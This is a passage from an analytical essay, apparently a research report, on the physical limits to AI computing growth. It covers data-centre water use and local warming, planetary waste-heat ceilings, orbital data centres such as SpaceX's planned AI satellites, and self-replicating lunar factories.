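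Water use can be a serious local problem. In the simulations, cooling towers evaporated 0.4 to 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with a median of 1.2. At the median, a gigawatt of computing equipment running at 70% of its rated power would use 7.4 billion litres a year. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 1.3 billion litres in 2021, or 29% of the city's consumption.

But operators can avoid most of this water use. Spraying water only when the air is above 20°C cut median use by 70%, and waiting until 30°C cut it by 98%. Dry coolers use no water, and in three-quarters of the simulated combinations of climate and coolant temperature they also used slightly less energy than cooling towers. Water shortages may therefore determine which coolers a site uses, but they don't limit how much computing the world can do.

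### Whether data centres warm their surroundings

The heat first goes into the local air. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ et al., 2026) used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 to examine land around thousands of data centres outside dense cities. The land surface was on average 2°C warmer after a data centre opened than in the years before. The difference was still 1°C at 4.5 kilometres, and some warming was detectable at 10 kilometres.

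Waste heat can't explain this result. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge 2026) reports that most of the sites draw only 10 to 20 megawatts. Spread over a circle 4.5 kilometres in radius, 20 megawatts comes to 0.3 watts per square metre, while sunlight at a sunny site averages 200.

Judge thinks concrete roofs and car parks caused the warming. They may have warmed the sites themselves, but they can't warm land several kilometres away. Builders would also have finished the roofs before the sites opened, whereas the measured rise coincides with opening. Marinoni and colleagues compared each place with its own past and not with similar places where no data centre opened, so something other than the data centres may have caused the warming. The blogger Andy Masley says even the largest changes in land temperature in the study would probably warm the air by a fraction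 of a degree at most.

Gigawatt sites could measurably warm the local air. One gigawatt spread over a circle with a radius of one kilometre is about 320 watts per square metre, more than the sun provides on average. Wind would dilute most of this heat. If air moved across a one-kilometre-wide site at 5 metres a second and the heat mixed to a height of 500 metres, the air would warm by about 0.3°C. Under the same conditions, a 100-gigawatt cluster 10 kilometres wide would warm it by about 3°C. Builders may therefore have to spread very large clusters out, even though chips work together best when they are close.

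### How much heat the planet can shed

Almost all the energy people use, whether in computers or elsewhere, becomes heat. The energy of a car's motion becomes heat in its brakes, tyres and the air. The light from a lamp becomes heat when the walls absorb it. A little energy stays in materials such as aluminium, and a little escapes to space as light or radio waves.

Because space is a vacuum, Earth can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared. Warmer objects radiate more, so extra heat warms the planet until it loses heat as fast as it gains heat.

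Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 70% of what it intercepts. People use about 20 terawatts of energy. To estimate how much warming a larger amount would cause, divide the added heat by Earth's surface area and by the climate response, which is the extra radiation that each degree of warming sends to space:

warming = added heat / (area × climate response)

Earth radiates about 1.2 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. Over its surface area of 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres, that comes to about 600 terawatts of extra heat per degree.

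The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessment supports this figure. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, estimate the climate response at 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, which implies 590 terawatts per degree. They also estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3°C. That implies 670 terawatts per degree, and their very likely range of 2 to 5°C implies 400 to 1,000. They expect the response to weaken as the planet warms, so later degrees would take less heat than the first.

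*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a simpler model, in which 600 terawatts would cause only 0.36°C of warming. The model leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat.

The heat released directly by human energy use has had little effect on global temperature so far. Today's energy use of 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by about 0.03°C. The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute estimates that direct heat accounts for around 3% of the current rate of warming. Greenhouse gases cause most of the rest. Heat from the 50 gigawatts of AI compute expected by the end of 2026 would warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

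Reaching 600 terawatts would take five doublings of world energy use, or about fourteen doublings of the power used for AI computing, starting from 50 gigawatts. World energy use would reach 600 terawatts in about ten years if it followed Binder's path for American electricity, doubling in four years and again in two, and each later doubling took 1.2 years. The lightweight solar power system that Binder designed could in theory reach that level in three months, by doubling every 16 days.

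### Which energy sources add heat

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat, including the heat a power plant discards while generating electricity. Fossil fuels also add their full heat, although their carbon dioxide causes far more warming. Power beamed from space adds all the energy that reaches the ground, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth. The waste heat from generating that power is released in orbit.

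Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway. The only addition is light that the ground would have reflected and the panel absorbs:

heat added per watt of electricity = (ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) / panel efficiency

The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and turn 20% into electricity. The other efficiencies are typical or plausible values.

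| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
| --- | --- |
| Fission, one-third efficient | 3 watts |
| Fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 watts |
| Power beamed from space, 85% efficient receiver | 1.2 watts |
| Solar on desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 watts |
| Solar on grassland that reflects 25% | 0.75 watts |
| Solar on dark ground or water that reflects 10% | none |

Solar power's advantage therefore depends on where the panels are. Balbi and Lingam estimate that solar power adds at most 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power, but their formula assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first part of Zhu and Zhu's series on AI and heat, calls solar "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects existing heat. That is true on dark ground, but panels in a bright desert could add more than one watt of heat per watt of electricity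 they supply.

If Binder's panels covered all land, they could generate 6,000 terawatts. If they also reflected 10% of sunlight where the land had reflected 25%, they would add about 4,500 terawatts of heat, enough for roughly 7°C of warming.

### Putting a date on the limit

Two papers from 2026 say how soon heat could become dangerous. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100°C. They calculate the time as

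time = k / growth rate

where k is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use must grow. They put k at 10, so at 15% a year the limit is 67 years away.

The equation gives 10 only if Earth starts at 255 kelvin, the temperature at which it radiates to space. Starting from the surface temperature of 288 kelvin gives 9.3, which brings the date forward by five years. The assumed growth rate matters much more. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about 15% a year, but the calculation applies that rate to all human energy use, which has grown by about 2% a year. If data centres alone grew at 15%, starting from 1.5% of the world's electricity, they would take about 40 years longer to reach the limit.

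Boiling is also a poor threshold, since people couldn't live on Earth long before then, as Rosenthal points out in *The Kelvin Limit*. Balbi and Lingam use 6°C as the level at which rapid warming might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. This table shows how long total energy use would take to reach each level from 20 terawatts:

| Growth in energy use | Enough for 1°C | Enough for 6°C | Kelvin limit (k = 10) |
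| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 170 years | 260 years | 500 years |
| 15% a year | 23 years | 35 years | 67 years |
| Doubling every 1.2 years | 6 years | 9 years | 17 years |

The 2% row is close to an older extrapolation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which has Earth boiling in a little over 400 years. UC San Diego reports that Murphy doesn't consider it a prediction and meant it to show that such growth can't continue. The same is true of Nachtrieb and Smith's extrapolation, and they list several reasons why growth in AI's energy use might slow. If that growth fell from 15% to 3%, their figure of 67 years would become 333.

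Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a much shorter deadline of 6.5 years. They estimate that the planet is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and that each degree takes 4.76×10²³ joules, so reaching 1.5°C would take another 1.42×10²³ joules. Earth now absorbs 2.19×10²² joules more each year than it radiates, and at that rate it would reach 1.5°C in 6.5 years.

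This calculation assumes that AI does not grow and that Earth's energy imbalance stays at its present 1.36 watts per square metre, which comes mainly from greenhouse gases. Using the IPCC's average imbalance for 2006 to 2018, 0.79 watts per square metre, would give 11 years. AI's 50 gigawatts adds only about 0.007% of the heat Earth gains each year, so slower AI growth would hardly change the date. The calculation also does not support the paper's claim that ecosystems would collapse irreversibly at 1.5°C.

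Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which heat from AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to give off an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over that period, 10 to 20 times all the energy people use today. To reach even the lower average, AI's power use would have to grow more than eightfold every year, while it now roughly doubles.

Their figure for heat capacity is more useful for showing how far warming would lag behind very fast growth. If world energy use doubled every year, it would pass 600 terawatts in five years. The heat released by then would have warmed the planet by only about 0.06°C. The true warming might be several times greater, because heat would have had less time to mix into the deep ocean. Either way, most of the warming would come later. If industry waited until the temperature was dangerous before slowing down, it could already be producing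 enough heat to push the temperature far higher.

### How far the ceiling could rise

More efficient chips would let the planet support more computing, but not more heat. At today's efficiency, 600 terawatts would run about 12,000 times as much compute as the world will have at the end of 2026. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency would raise that to more than a million times. If power use still doubled at the same rate, the planet would warm just as fast as it would without the improvement.

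Choosing dark sites for solar panels reduces the planet's total heat, whereas putting data centres in cold places only makes them easier to cool. Manufacturers could also make panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use. For silicon cells, that light carries about a fifth of the energy in sunlight, so such panels could reflect about as much sunlight as grassland does.

Removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere would let more heat escape. According to Forster and colleagues, the carbon dioxide that people had added by 2019 traps 2.16 watts per square metre. Removing all of it would allow another 1,100 terawatts of direct heat. If the limit were otherwise 600 terawatts, that would be about one and a half more doublings. The removal would take an enormous amount of industry and energy, which an economy 30 times today's size might have.

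Another option is to reflect more sunlight. Offsetting 600 terawatts would require reflecting about 0.5% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Doing this on the ground would mean making an area about the size of Australia reflect an additional 40% of the light that reaches it. Tiny particles in the air could do it with much less material. Air pollution already cools the planet by about 1.1 watts per square metre, or 560 terawatts, although the IPCC's range is 0.4 to 1.7 watts per square metre.

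Reflection on this scale is therefore physically possible, but it would have to double every time the heat did. Reflecting 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would offset 12,000 terawatts, a little over four doublings from 600 terawatts. It would leave less light for crops and solar panels and could change rainfall. If nobody replaced the particles as they fell out of the air, the warming they had held back would follow.

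Machines would tolerate a hotter planet better than people would. Dry coolers work as long as the coolant is hotter than the air, and Rubin can already use coolant at 45°C. A few degrees of warming would make cooling more expensive but wouldn't stop data centres from running. Crops, wildlife and people would suffer well before heat stopped the data centres, so it would limit industry on Earth mainly if whoever controlled that industry chose to protect them.

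## Data centres in orbit

Satellites can collect sunlight around the clock and radiate their waste heat directly into space. Several companies therefore want to put AI data centres in orbit, where they would need no land, cooling water or grid connection.

### What orbit offers

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, so the satellites are almost always in sunlight. Sunlight in space carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, while a sunny site on the ground averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. In orbit, panels that convert 25% of the sunlight would yield 340 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt would take about 2.9 square kilometres of panels. Binder's lightweight panels would need 25 square kilometres to produce the same power on the ground, plus batteries for the night.

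Satellites also avoid the long waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in June, the rocket company SpaceX argues that this would let it put new chips to work sooner than its competitors. But according to the same filing, SpaceX brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. Because it can build this fast on the ground, it has less to gain from avoiding those waits.

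Data centres in low orbit would still heat the Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, about a quarter of the infrared from an upright panel hits the planet. If the solar panels absorb 90% of the sunlight and turn 25% into electricity, the satellite gives off 3.6 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, and about 0.9 watts reach Earth. Solar panels on grassland add 0.75 watts of heat per watt of electricity. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, less than 1% of the heat would reach Earth on average. Low orbit solves the problem of cooling a data centre, but an industry that had reached the planet's heat limit would have to put its computers much further away.

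### How large the radiators must be

Like Earth itself, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that each square metre of surface radiates:

heat = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how close the surface comes to a perfect radiator, and good coatings reach about 0.9. At 330 kelvin (57°C), one side of a panel radiates 605 watts per square metre and both sides together about 1,210. The radiator area for one gigawatt is then

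10⁹ / 1,210 ≈ 830,000 square metres

or 0.83 square kilometres. The satellite can keep its radiators edge-on to the sun, so they absorb little sunlight. They can't avoid the infrared that Earth gives off, which at 600 kilometres adds about 110 watts per square metre of panel. That raises the area to 0.91 square kilometres, still only about a third of the area of the solar panels.

Running the radiators 20 degrees hotter would make them about a fifth smaller, but the chips would have to work with hotter coolant. Nvidia's Rubin chips can already be cooled with water at 45°C, which is close to what a 57°C radiator requires.

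Radiators need much less power than the fans and chillers of an ordinary data centre. SpaceX claims a tenfold reduction in the power used for cooling. This would save little compared with the best designs on the ground, where cooling and electrical losses together can be as low as 7 to 8% of the power the computers use.

### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX's first AI satellite, AI1, would have 150 kilowatts of computing at peak and 120 on average, with a wingspan of 70 metres, according to *Starmind*, the project's web page. The chips in one of Nvidia's Rubin racks draw about 130 kilowatts, so each satellite would carry roughly one rack. The satellites would send their results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, which would relay them to the ground.

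SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, to make the satellites. In June, Uko (2026) reported in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* that the factory's target is a gigawatt a year by late 2027, and that Musk says 100 gigawatts may be possible by 2030. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, a gigawatt requires about 8,300 satellites. SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit in March 2026, so Gigasat would have to make nearly that many every year to reach its first target.

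Reported launch dates vary. In the June filing, SpaceX expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX told potential investors it was aiming for demonstrations in late 2027. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Musk promised in August that Nvidia hardware would be in orbit in 2027. These dates are compatible if the 2027 satellites are only demonstrations.

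SpaceX has also asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The application specifies 100 gigawatts of new computing a year, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). With satellites the size of AI1, that would take

100,000,000 kW / 120 kW ≈ 833,000 satellites a year

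so SpaceX would use up the million in about 14 months. It would need much larger satellites or permission for many more. The FCC has invited public comments but had not authorised any of the satellites by the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

SpaceX told the FCC that space would offer the cheapest AI computing "within a few years", according to Scientific American. But it told investors that its orbital computing projects "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Gizmodo. The warning is weak evidence, because companies selling shares have to list what could go wrong. SpaceX makes two more specific admissions in the same investor filing: large numbers of AI satellites will make economic sense only if its Starship rocket becomes fully reusable, and the company needs far more AI chips than it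 can currently get.

### Other projects and the first test in orbit

The startup Starcloud has already run AI computing in orbit, although SpaceX says in the filing that nobody has yet tried. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The next month it used the chip to run Gemma, one of Google's language models, and to train a language model in space for the first time, according to The Next Web. Starcloud planned to launch a 200-kilowatt satellite in October 2026, with nearly 300 times the power a single H100 uses.

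The test showed that a commercial AI chip can survive launch and work in orbit for at least several weeks, but not how many chips would still work after five years. Fast particles from the sun and deep space flip bits in memory and gradually damage transistors. Heavy shielding against them would add launch mass. SpaceX acknowledges that tests on the ground can't fully reproduce these conditions.

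Google plans to build clusters of 81 satellites carrying its own AI chips, under the name Project Suncatcher. It intends to launch two test satellites with the satellite company Planet Labs by early 2027. Blue Origin has applied to the FCC to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, and China's Adaspace is working on a similar idea.

### What it would cost

An orbital data centre replaces the building, power supply and cooling of an ordinary one with a satellite and a rocket launch. On the ground, everything except the chips costs about $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). An orbital data centre can compete on construction cost only if the launch and the satellite, excluding its chips, together cost less than that.

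SpaceX gives AI1's output as 70 kilowatts per ton. If these are metric tons, each kilowatt of output requires about 14 kilograms of mass. The launch prices in the table come from SpaceX's filing, which cites NASA for the first two. The last price is SpaceX's goal for Starship, a 99% reduction from the historical average.

| Rocket | Price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
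| Historical average | $18,500 | $264,000 |
| First Falcon 9 (2010) | $2,700 | $39,000 |
| Starship, if it meets the goal | $185 | $2,600 |

At the Falcon price, launch alone would cost about as much as the most expensive ground infrastructure. If Starship met its goal, at least $7,400 per kilowatt would be left for the satellite. Excluding its chips, an AI1 would then have to cost less than about $900,000 to match the cheapest ground sites, or less than $4.5 million to match the most expensive.

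Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* also finds that the economics of orbital data centres depend on Starship. It estimates that launching 1,000 AI chips with their supporting hardware would cost about $74,000 per chip on Falcon 9 and $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship. Binder's estimate for a server on the ground works out at about $53,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre.

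Even very cheap launches wouldn't make computing much cheaper. SpaceX's filing cites an estimate by Patel's firm SemiAnalysis that construction accounts for about 30% of the capital cost of AI computing. Processors and other equipment make up the other 70%, which moving to orbit wouldn't change. Running a kilowatt of chips for five years on grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $2,600. Launching the same kilowatt on a Starship that met its price goal would cost the same amount, so the savings on electricity would roughly cover the launch.

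### Repairs and links between satellites

SpaceX plans to test chips thoroughly before launch to find weak ones, and to shift work to other satellites when chips fail. It doesn't plan to repair chips in orbit.

Being unable to repair satellites could cost more than free power saves. Suppose 5% of the remaining chips are lost each year to faults that a technician could fix on the ground. Over five years, the satellite would lose about 12% of its potential computing. Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, with 70% of it for equipment, implies $35,000 of equipment per kilowatt. Losing 12% of that wastes about $4,000, compared with $2,600 saved on electricity. The 5% is only an example, and the loss would equal the saving at about 3% a year.

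SpaceX also expects its satellites to wear out before the computers inside them. If a satellite wore out in five years, chips that were still useful might be lost. That would be especially wasteful during a chip shortage, when old chips stay valuable. In March, Patel said some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

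Links between satellites are another problem, mostly for training. Data centres on the ground usually connect their racks through layers of switches, so any rack can exchange data with any other at high speed. Satellites would form a mesh, in which each one sends laser signals to only a few neighbours, so messages to the rest would travel in several hops.

The difference shows up in bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between two halves of a computer. Suppose 10,000 satellites, carrying 1.2 gigawatts of computing, form a square grid with 100 on each side. If each is linked only to its nearest neighbours, 100 links cross the middle. A full switched network could carry the equivalent of 5,000 links between the two halves, 50 times as much. With four times as many satellites, it could carry 100 times as much as the grid, because the number of grid links across the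 middle grows only with the square root of the number of satellites.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so slow links leave chips idle. Answering a user's question can often be done within one rack. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares the cost and networking of data centres in orbit and on the ground. It concludes that running models in low orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive. SpaceX also presents its satellites mainly as a way to run models. Running models takes a large share of AI compute, so satellites could still be useful even if slow links make them a poor choice for training large models.

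### Orbit doesn't provide more chips

A rack in orbit gets its power from a different source but needs the same processors and memory as one on the ground. Making chips for 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would occupy 350 EUV machines if the satellites required the same mix of wafers as Nvidia's Rubin systems on the ground. That is half of the roughly 700 machines that Patel expects to exist in 2030. Musk's figure for 2030 therefore depends on SpaceX either getting half the world's possible output of AI chips or making its own in large numbers at Terafab, its planned chip factory.

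Patel doesn't expect AI chips in space to matter this decade. That fits Patel's forecast that EUV machines, rather than power, will be the main limit by 2030. Power is also a small part of the cost. On Patel's figures, free electricity would save only about 10 cents for each hour an H100 runs.

SpaceX's near-term plans also put most of the computing on the ground. Musk said in October that the company could add about 10 gigawatts there in 2027, while Gigasat is meant to reach a rate of one gigawatt a year only towards the end of that year. SpaceX has the money to pursue both. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company expects its capital spending to roughly double in the last quarter of 2026, to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

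Patel's case would be weaker if power ran short. EUV machines could support 200 gigawatts of new AI computing in 2030, which might need more generating capacity than turbine and solar manufacturers can supply. If operators on the ground could power only half of those chips, the rest could run on satellites. The same could happen after superintelligence if chip production grew quickly while governments delayed new power plants. Until there are more chips than the ground can power, putting them in orbit adds little to the world's total computing.

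### How many launches it would take

SpaceX estimates in the filing that adding 100 gigawatts a year would require thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of satellites, assuming 100 kilowatts per tonne. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, it would take 1.43 million tonnes. Starship's current version is designed to carry 100 tonnes per launch, and SpaceX hopes a later version will carry 200.

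| Computing sent to orbit each year | AI1 satellites | Launches a day at 100 tonnes | At 200 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW (Gigasat's first target) | 8,300 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 GW | 83,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 GW (world additions expected in 2027) | 417,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 GW (SpaceX's goal) | 833,000 | 39 | 20 |
| 200 GW (EUV limit in 2030) | 1.7 million | 78 | 39 |

Today's rockets can't lift nearly enough. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX's Falcon rockets lift about 2,500 tonnes a year and the rest of the world's rockets about 300, according to a Chinese transcript of the call (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录*). A year of Falcon launches could carry only 175 megawatts of AI1 satellites. Musk's goal for Starship is well over a million tonnes a year, and perhaps ten million eventually.

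By October, Starship had released Starlink V3 satellites, the model on which SpaceX is basing its AI satellites. SpaceX also planned to try catching both stages of the rocket in 2026 so that it could reuse them. In August, Musk hoped for at least one launch a day within about a year. Even daily launches would carry only 2.6 gigawatts of AI1s a year, about 5% of what Patel expects the world to add in 2027.

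For the next few years, the number of launches will limit how much computing is in orbit, and the supply of chips will limit the world's total. At 100 tonnes per launch, Starship would have to fly 78 times a day to carry every AI chip that EUV machines could support in 2030. With fewer flights, some chips would have to stay on the ground, but this would limit the world's total only if there were no room or power for them there.

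A fixed launch rate also limits the total computing power in orbit, because satellites wear out. If they lasted five years, 39 launches a day could sustain at most 500 gigawatts. After that, every new satellite would replace an old one. The total could keep growing only if SpaceX launched more often, carried more per launch or got more computing from each tonne, for example by using more efficient chips.

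Making more rockets would probably be easier than making more EUV machines, provided that SpaceX can reuse the rockets quickly. If each ship could fly again after ten days, 39 launches a day would need a fleet of 390 ships, far fewer than the number of cars a factory makes in a week. SpaceX would also need many more launch pads and fuel plants. Aviation regulators would have to approve the flights, and their current rules don't let Starship return to its launch site without a waiver.

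Crowding could become a problem before the supply of rockets does. Starlink's satellites made more than 1,000 manoeuvres a day in 2025 to avoid collisions. If manoeuvres rose only in proportion to the number of satellites, a million satellites would make over 100,000 a day. SpaceX warns that a cyberattack or other hostile act could set off a chain of collisions that would make some orbits unusable for a long time.

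Fuel limits how fast satellites launched from Earth could multiply. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which contains about 50 terajoules of energy. The 100 tonnes of satellites it carries would generate 7 megawatts and take 83 days to produce that much energy. By the payback rule for power plants, the satellites couldn't double faster than about every two months, even if making them took no energy. That is fast enough for an industry that doubles every year, but far slower than Binder's solar panels on the ground. Building satellites on the Moon would avoid burning most of this fuel.

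## Factories on the Moon and in deep space

Building satellites on the Moon would save most of the energy it takes to launch them. To leave the Moon for good, an object has to reach 2.4 kilometres a second, compared with 11.2 on Earth. The energy this takes rises with the square of the speed v:

energy per kilogram = v²/2

Escaping the Moon's gravity takes at least 2.9 megajoules per kilogram, while escaping Earth's takes at least 63, or 22 times as much. Rockets need far more than the minimum because they burn most of their fuel to lift the rest of it. A Starship launch burns methane containing about 500 megajoules of energy for each kilogram of satellites, and only takes them to low orbit.

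Lunar factories could launch cargo without rockets, because the Moon has no air. A mass driver is a long track of electromagnets that speeds up a carrier, which releases its cargo at the end. Accelerating at 100 times Earth's gravity, the carrier would reach lunar escape speed in 2.9 kilometres. On Earth, an object leaving such a track at 11 kilometres a second would burn up in the air.

If the mass driver wasted half its electricity, one of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would take about a day to generate the energy used to launch it, compared with 83 days for a Starship launch. A satellite launched from the Moon would have to brake to enter low Earth orbit, but it could instead stay further out, where almost none of its heat would reach Earth.

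Lunar soil is about 40% oxygen and 20% silicon by mass, and it also contains aluminium and iron. Factories could use these to make solar cells, frames and radiators, which make up much of a satellite's weight.

Keeping the computers on the Moon would achieve much less. *The Moon Should Be a Computer* (Shams, 2025) argues that covering half the Moon with chips and solar panels could support a billion times the computing of Colossus, which then drew 150 megawatts. At Colossus's efficiency, that would take more than ten times all the sunlight that hits the Moon. Panels covering half the surface and converting 25% of the light would yield about 1,600 terawatts, enough to power 11 million copies of Colossus. That is less than three times the 600 terawatts of heat that would warm Earth by a degree, so going far beyond Earth's limit would require solar collectors in deep space.

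### What the Moon lacks

The Moon is short of copper, sodium and the halogens, according to *Lunar Demandite*, a study of what spacecraft builders could make from lunar materials. The halogens include iodine, which Binder's lightweight solar film uses, and fluorine, which some proposed lunar refineries would use to dissolve soil. The film is also mostly plastic, which contains carbon, another element that is scarce on the Moon. Lunar factories would probably make silicon cells instead, and would have to import chemicals such as fluorine and recycle them.

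The Moon's water, carbon and nitrogen are concentrated in permanently shadowed craters near its poles. *Self Replicating Machines 2* estimates that the ground there is about 5.6% ice and that the Moon has 100 million to a billion tonnes of ice in total. If each tonne of new machinery used a tenth of a tonne of ice, that would be enough for 1 to 10 billion tonnes of machinery. An industry that started at 100 tonnes and doubled every year would reach that size in 23 to 27 years.

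The Moon also has no suppliers, so a factory there would have to make any bearing or solvent it needed, or wait for a shipment from Earth.

Lunar nights are a problem for both power and heat. At most sites, night lasts about 350 hours, so running through it takes about 30 times as much storage as a 12-hour night on Earth. With Binder's iron-air batteries, building that much storage takes energy equal to 56 days of the power it supplies, compared with about two days on Earth.

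Some ridges near the Moon's poles get sunlight much more of the time than places nearer the equator. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) assumes that solar-powered factories could run 70% of the time on those ridges, compared with 40% nearer the equator. In its model, that difference changes the final size of the industry more than tenfold, because the lost working time compounds with every round of building. Nuclear reactors would avoid the problem, and a US government order calls for some on the Moon by 2030, according to Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon*.

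Factories would have to radiate all their waste heat. At noon near the Moon's equator, the ground reaches about 120°C, and an upright radiator at 57°C would absorb heat from it almost as fast as it could radiate heat away. Engineers would have to point radiators at the sky and shade them, or run them hotter. At night the ground falls to about −170°C, so even idle machines would need heaters.

### NASA's self-copying factory

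In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. An ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, but one that first made copies of itself would take less than 20, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). NASA commissioned a larger study the next summer, and four of its participants designed such a factory.

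*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a design for a lunar factory. A 100-tonne "seed" lands and unpacks itself over a year into a disc 120 metres wide. Robots melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which separates it into metals and other materials. Other machines cast parts and finish them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts into new machines around the edge of the disc. A roof of solar cells provides 1.7 megawatts of power.

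The team started by assuming that the seed could make its own mass in one working year, then roughly estimated the equipment this would take. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the report, gives 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment, using 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power.

The section also counts two calendar years for each working year, which fits a solar-powered factory that stops at night. It calculates growth in two ways:

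| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each factory builds its own copy | Output if all factories build together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 tonnes a year | 8,300 tonnes a year |
| 10 | 20 | 51,000 tonnes a year | 1.2 million tonnes a year |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million tonnes a year | 3.7 billion tonnes a year |

Output grows faster in the last column because new machines start work as soon as they are finished, as in the von Neumann calculation. It doubles every 0.69 working years, or about 1.4 calendar years. That is slightly longer than the 1.2 years Binder calculates for industry on Earth with construction lags.

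NASA never funded the project. The agency's head, Robert Frosch, had pushed for the study but left when the government changed in 1981.

### Why closure matters

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without imports. Earlier studies of space manufacturing found that 90 to 96% closure was achievable. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

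A factory with 95% closure sounds nearly independent, but its imports grow as fast as it does. Suppose an industry starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year:

| Year | New machinery | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99.9% closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes |
| 11 | 102,000 tonnes | 5,100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 21 | 105 million tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes | 105,000 tonnes |

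Landing one tonne on the Moon takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit, by the ratio Metzger and colleagues use. Musk's goal of launching a million tonnes a year to orbit would therefore be enough to land 250,000 tonnes a year. At 95% closure, with the other 5% imported, that would support 5 million tonnes of new machinery a year. This industry would pass that level in year 17, and its annual additions could not grow further unless launches increased. Raising closure to 99.9% would allow fewer than six more doublings.

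Full closure may not even be possible for a given design, because making a part takes machines that have parts of their own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that aren't yet on the list. Those new kinds need others in turn, so the total is

1,000 / (1 − r)

The list ends at 2,000 kinds if *r* is 0.5 and at 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. It never ends if *r* is 1 or more. Designers can lower *r* by using the same simple parts in many machines.

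Chips are the hardest part to make locally. A single EUV machine weighs more than 100 tonnes, which is more than NASA's whole seed, and a lunar industry would also have to replace ASML's thousands of suppliers. NASA's team aimed for complete closure and included a chip plant, but Freitas and Merkle put the plant at 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts. Such a plant might make the simple chips that control a digger, but not modern AI processors. *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, from Space Settlement Progress, describes a more recent proposal that would keep importing processors, precision sensors, high-tolerance bearings and reactor cores.

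Importing AI chips from Earth would be practical for a long time because they weigh little. If each Rubin processor weighed a kilogram with its memory and mounting, a gigawatt's worth would weigh about 550 tonnes, compared with about 14,000 tonnes for the complete satellites. Even if landing each tonne on the Moon required four tonnes in low orbit, sending only the chips would cut the mass launched from Earth more than sixfold.

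### Building up from 12 tonnes

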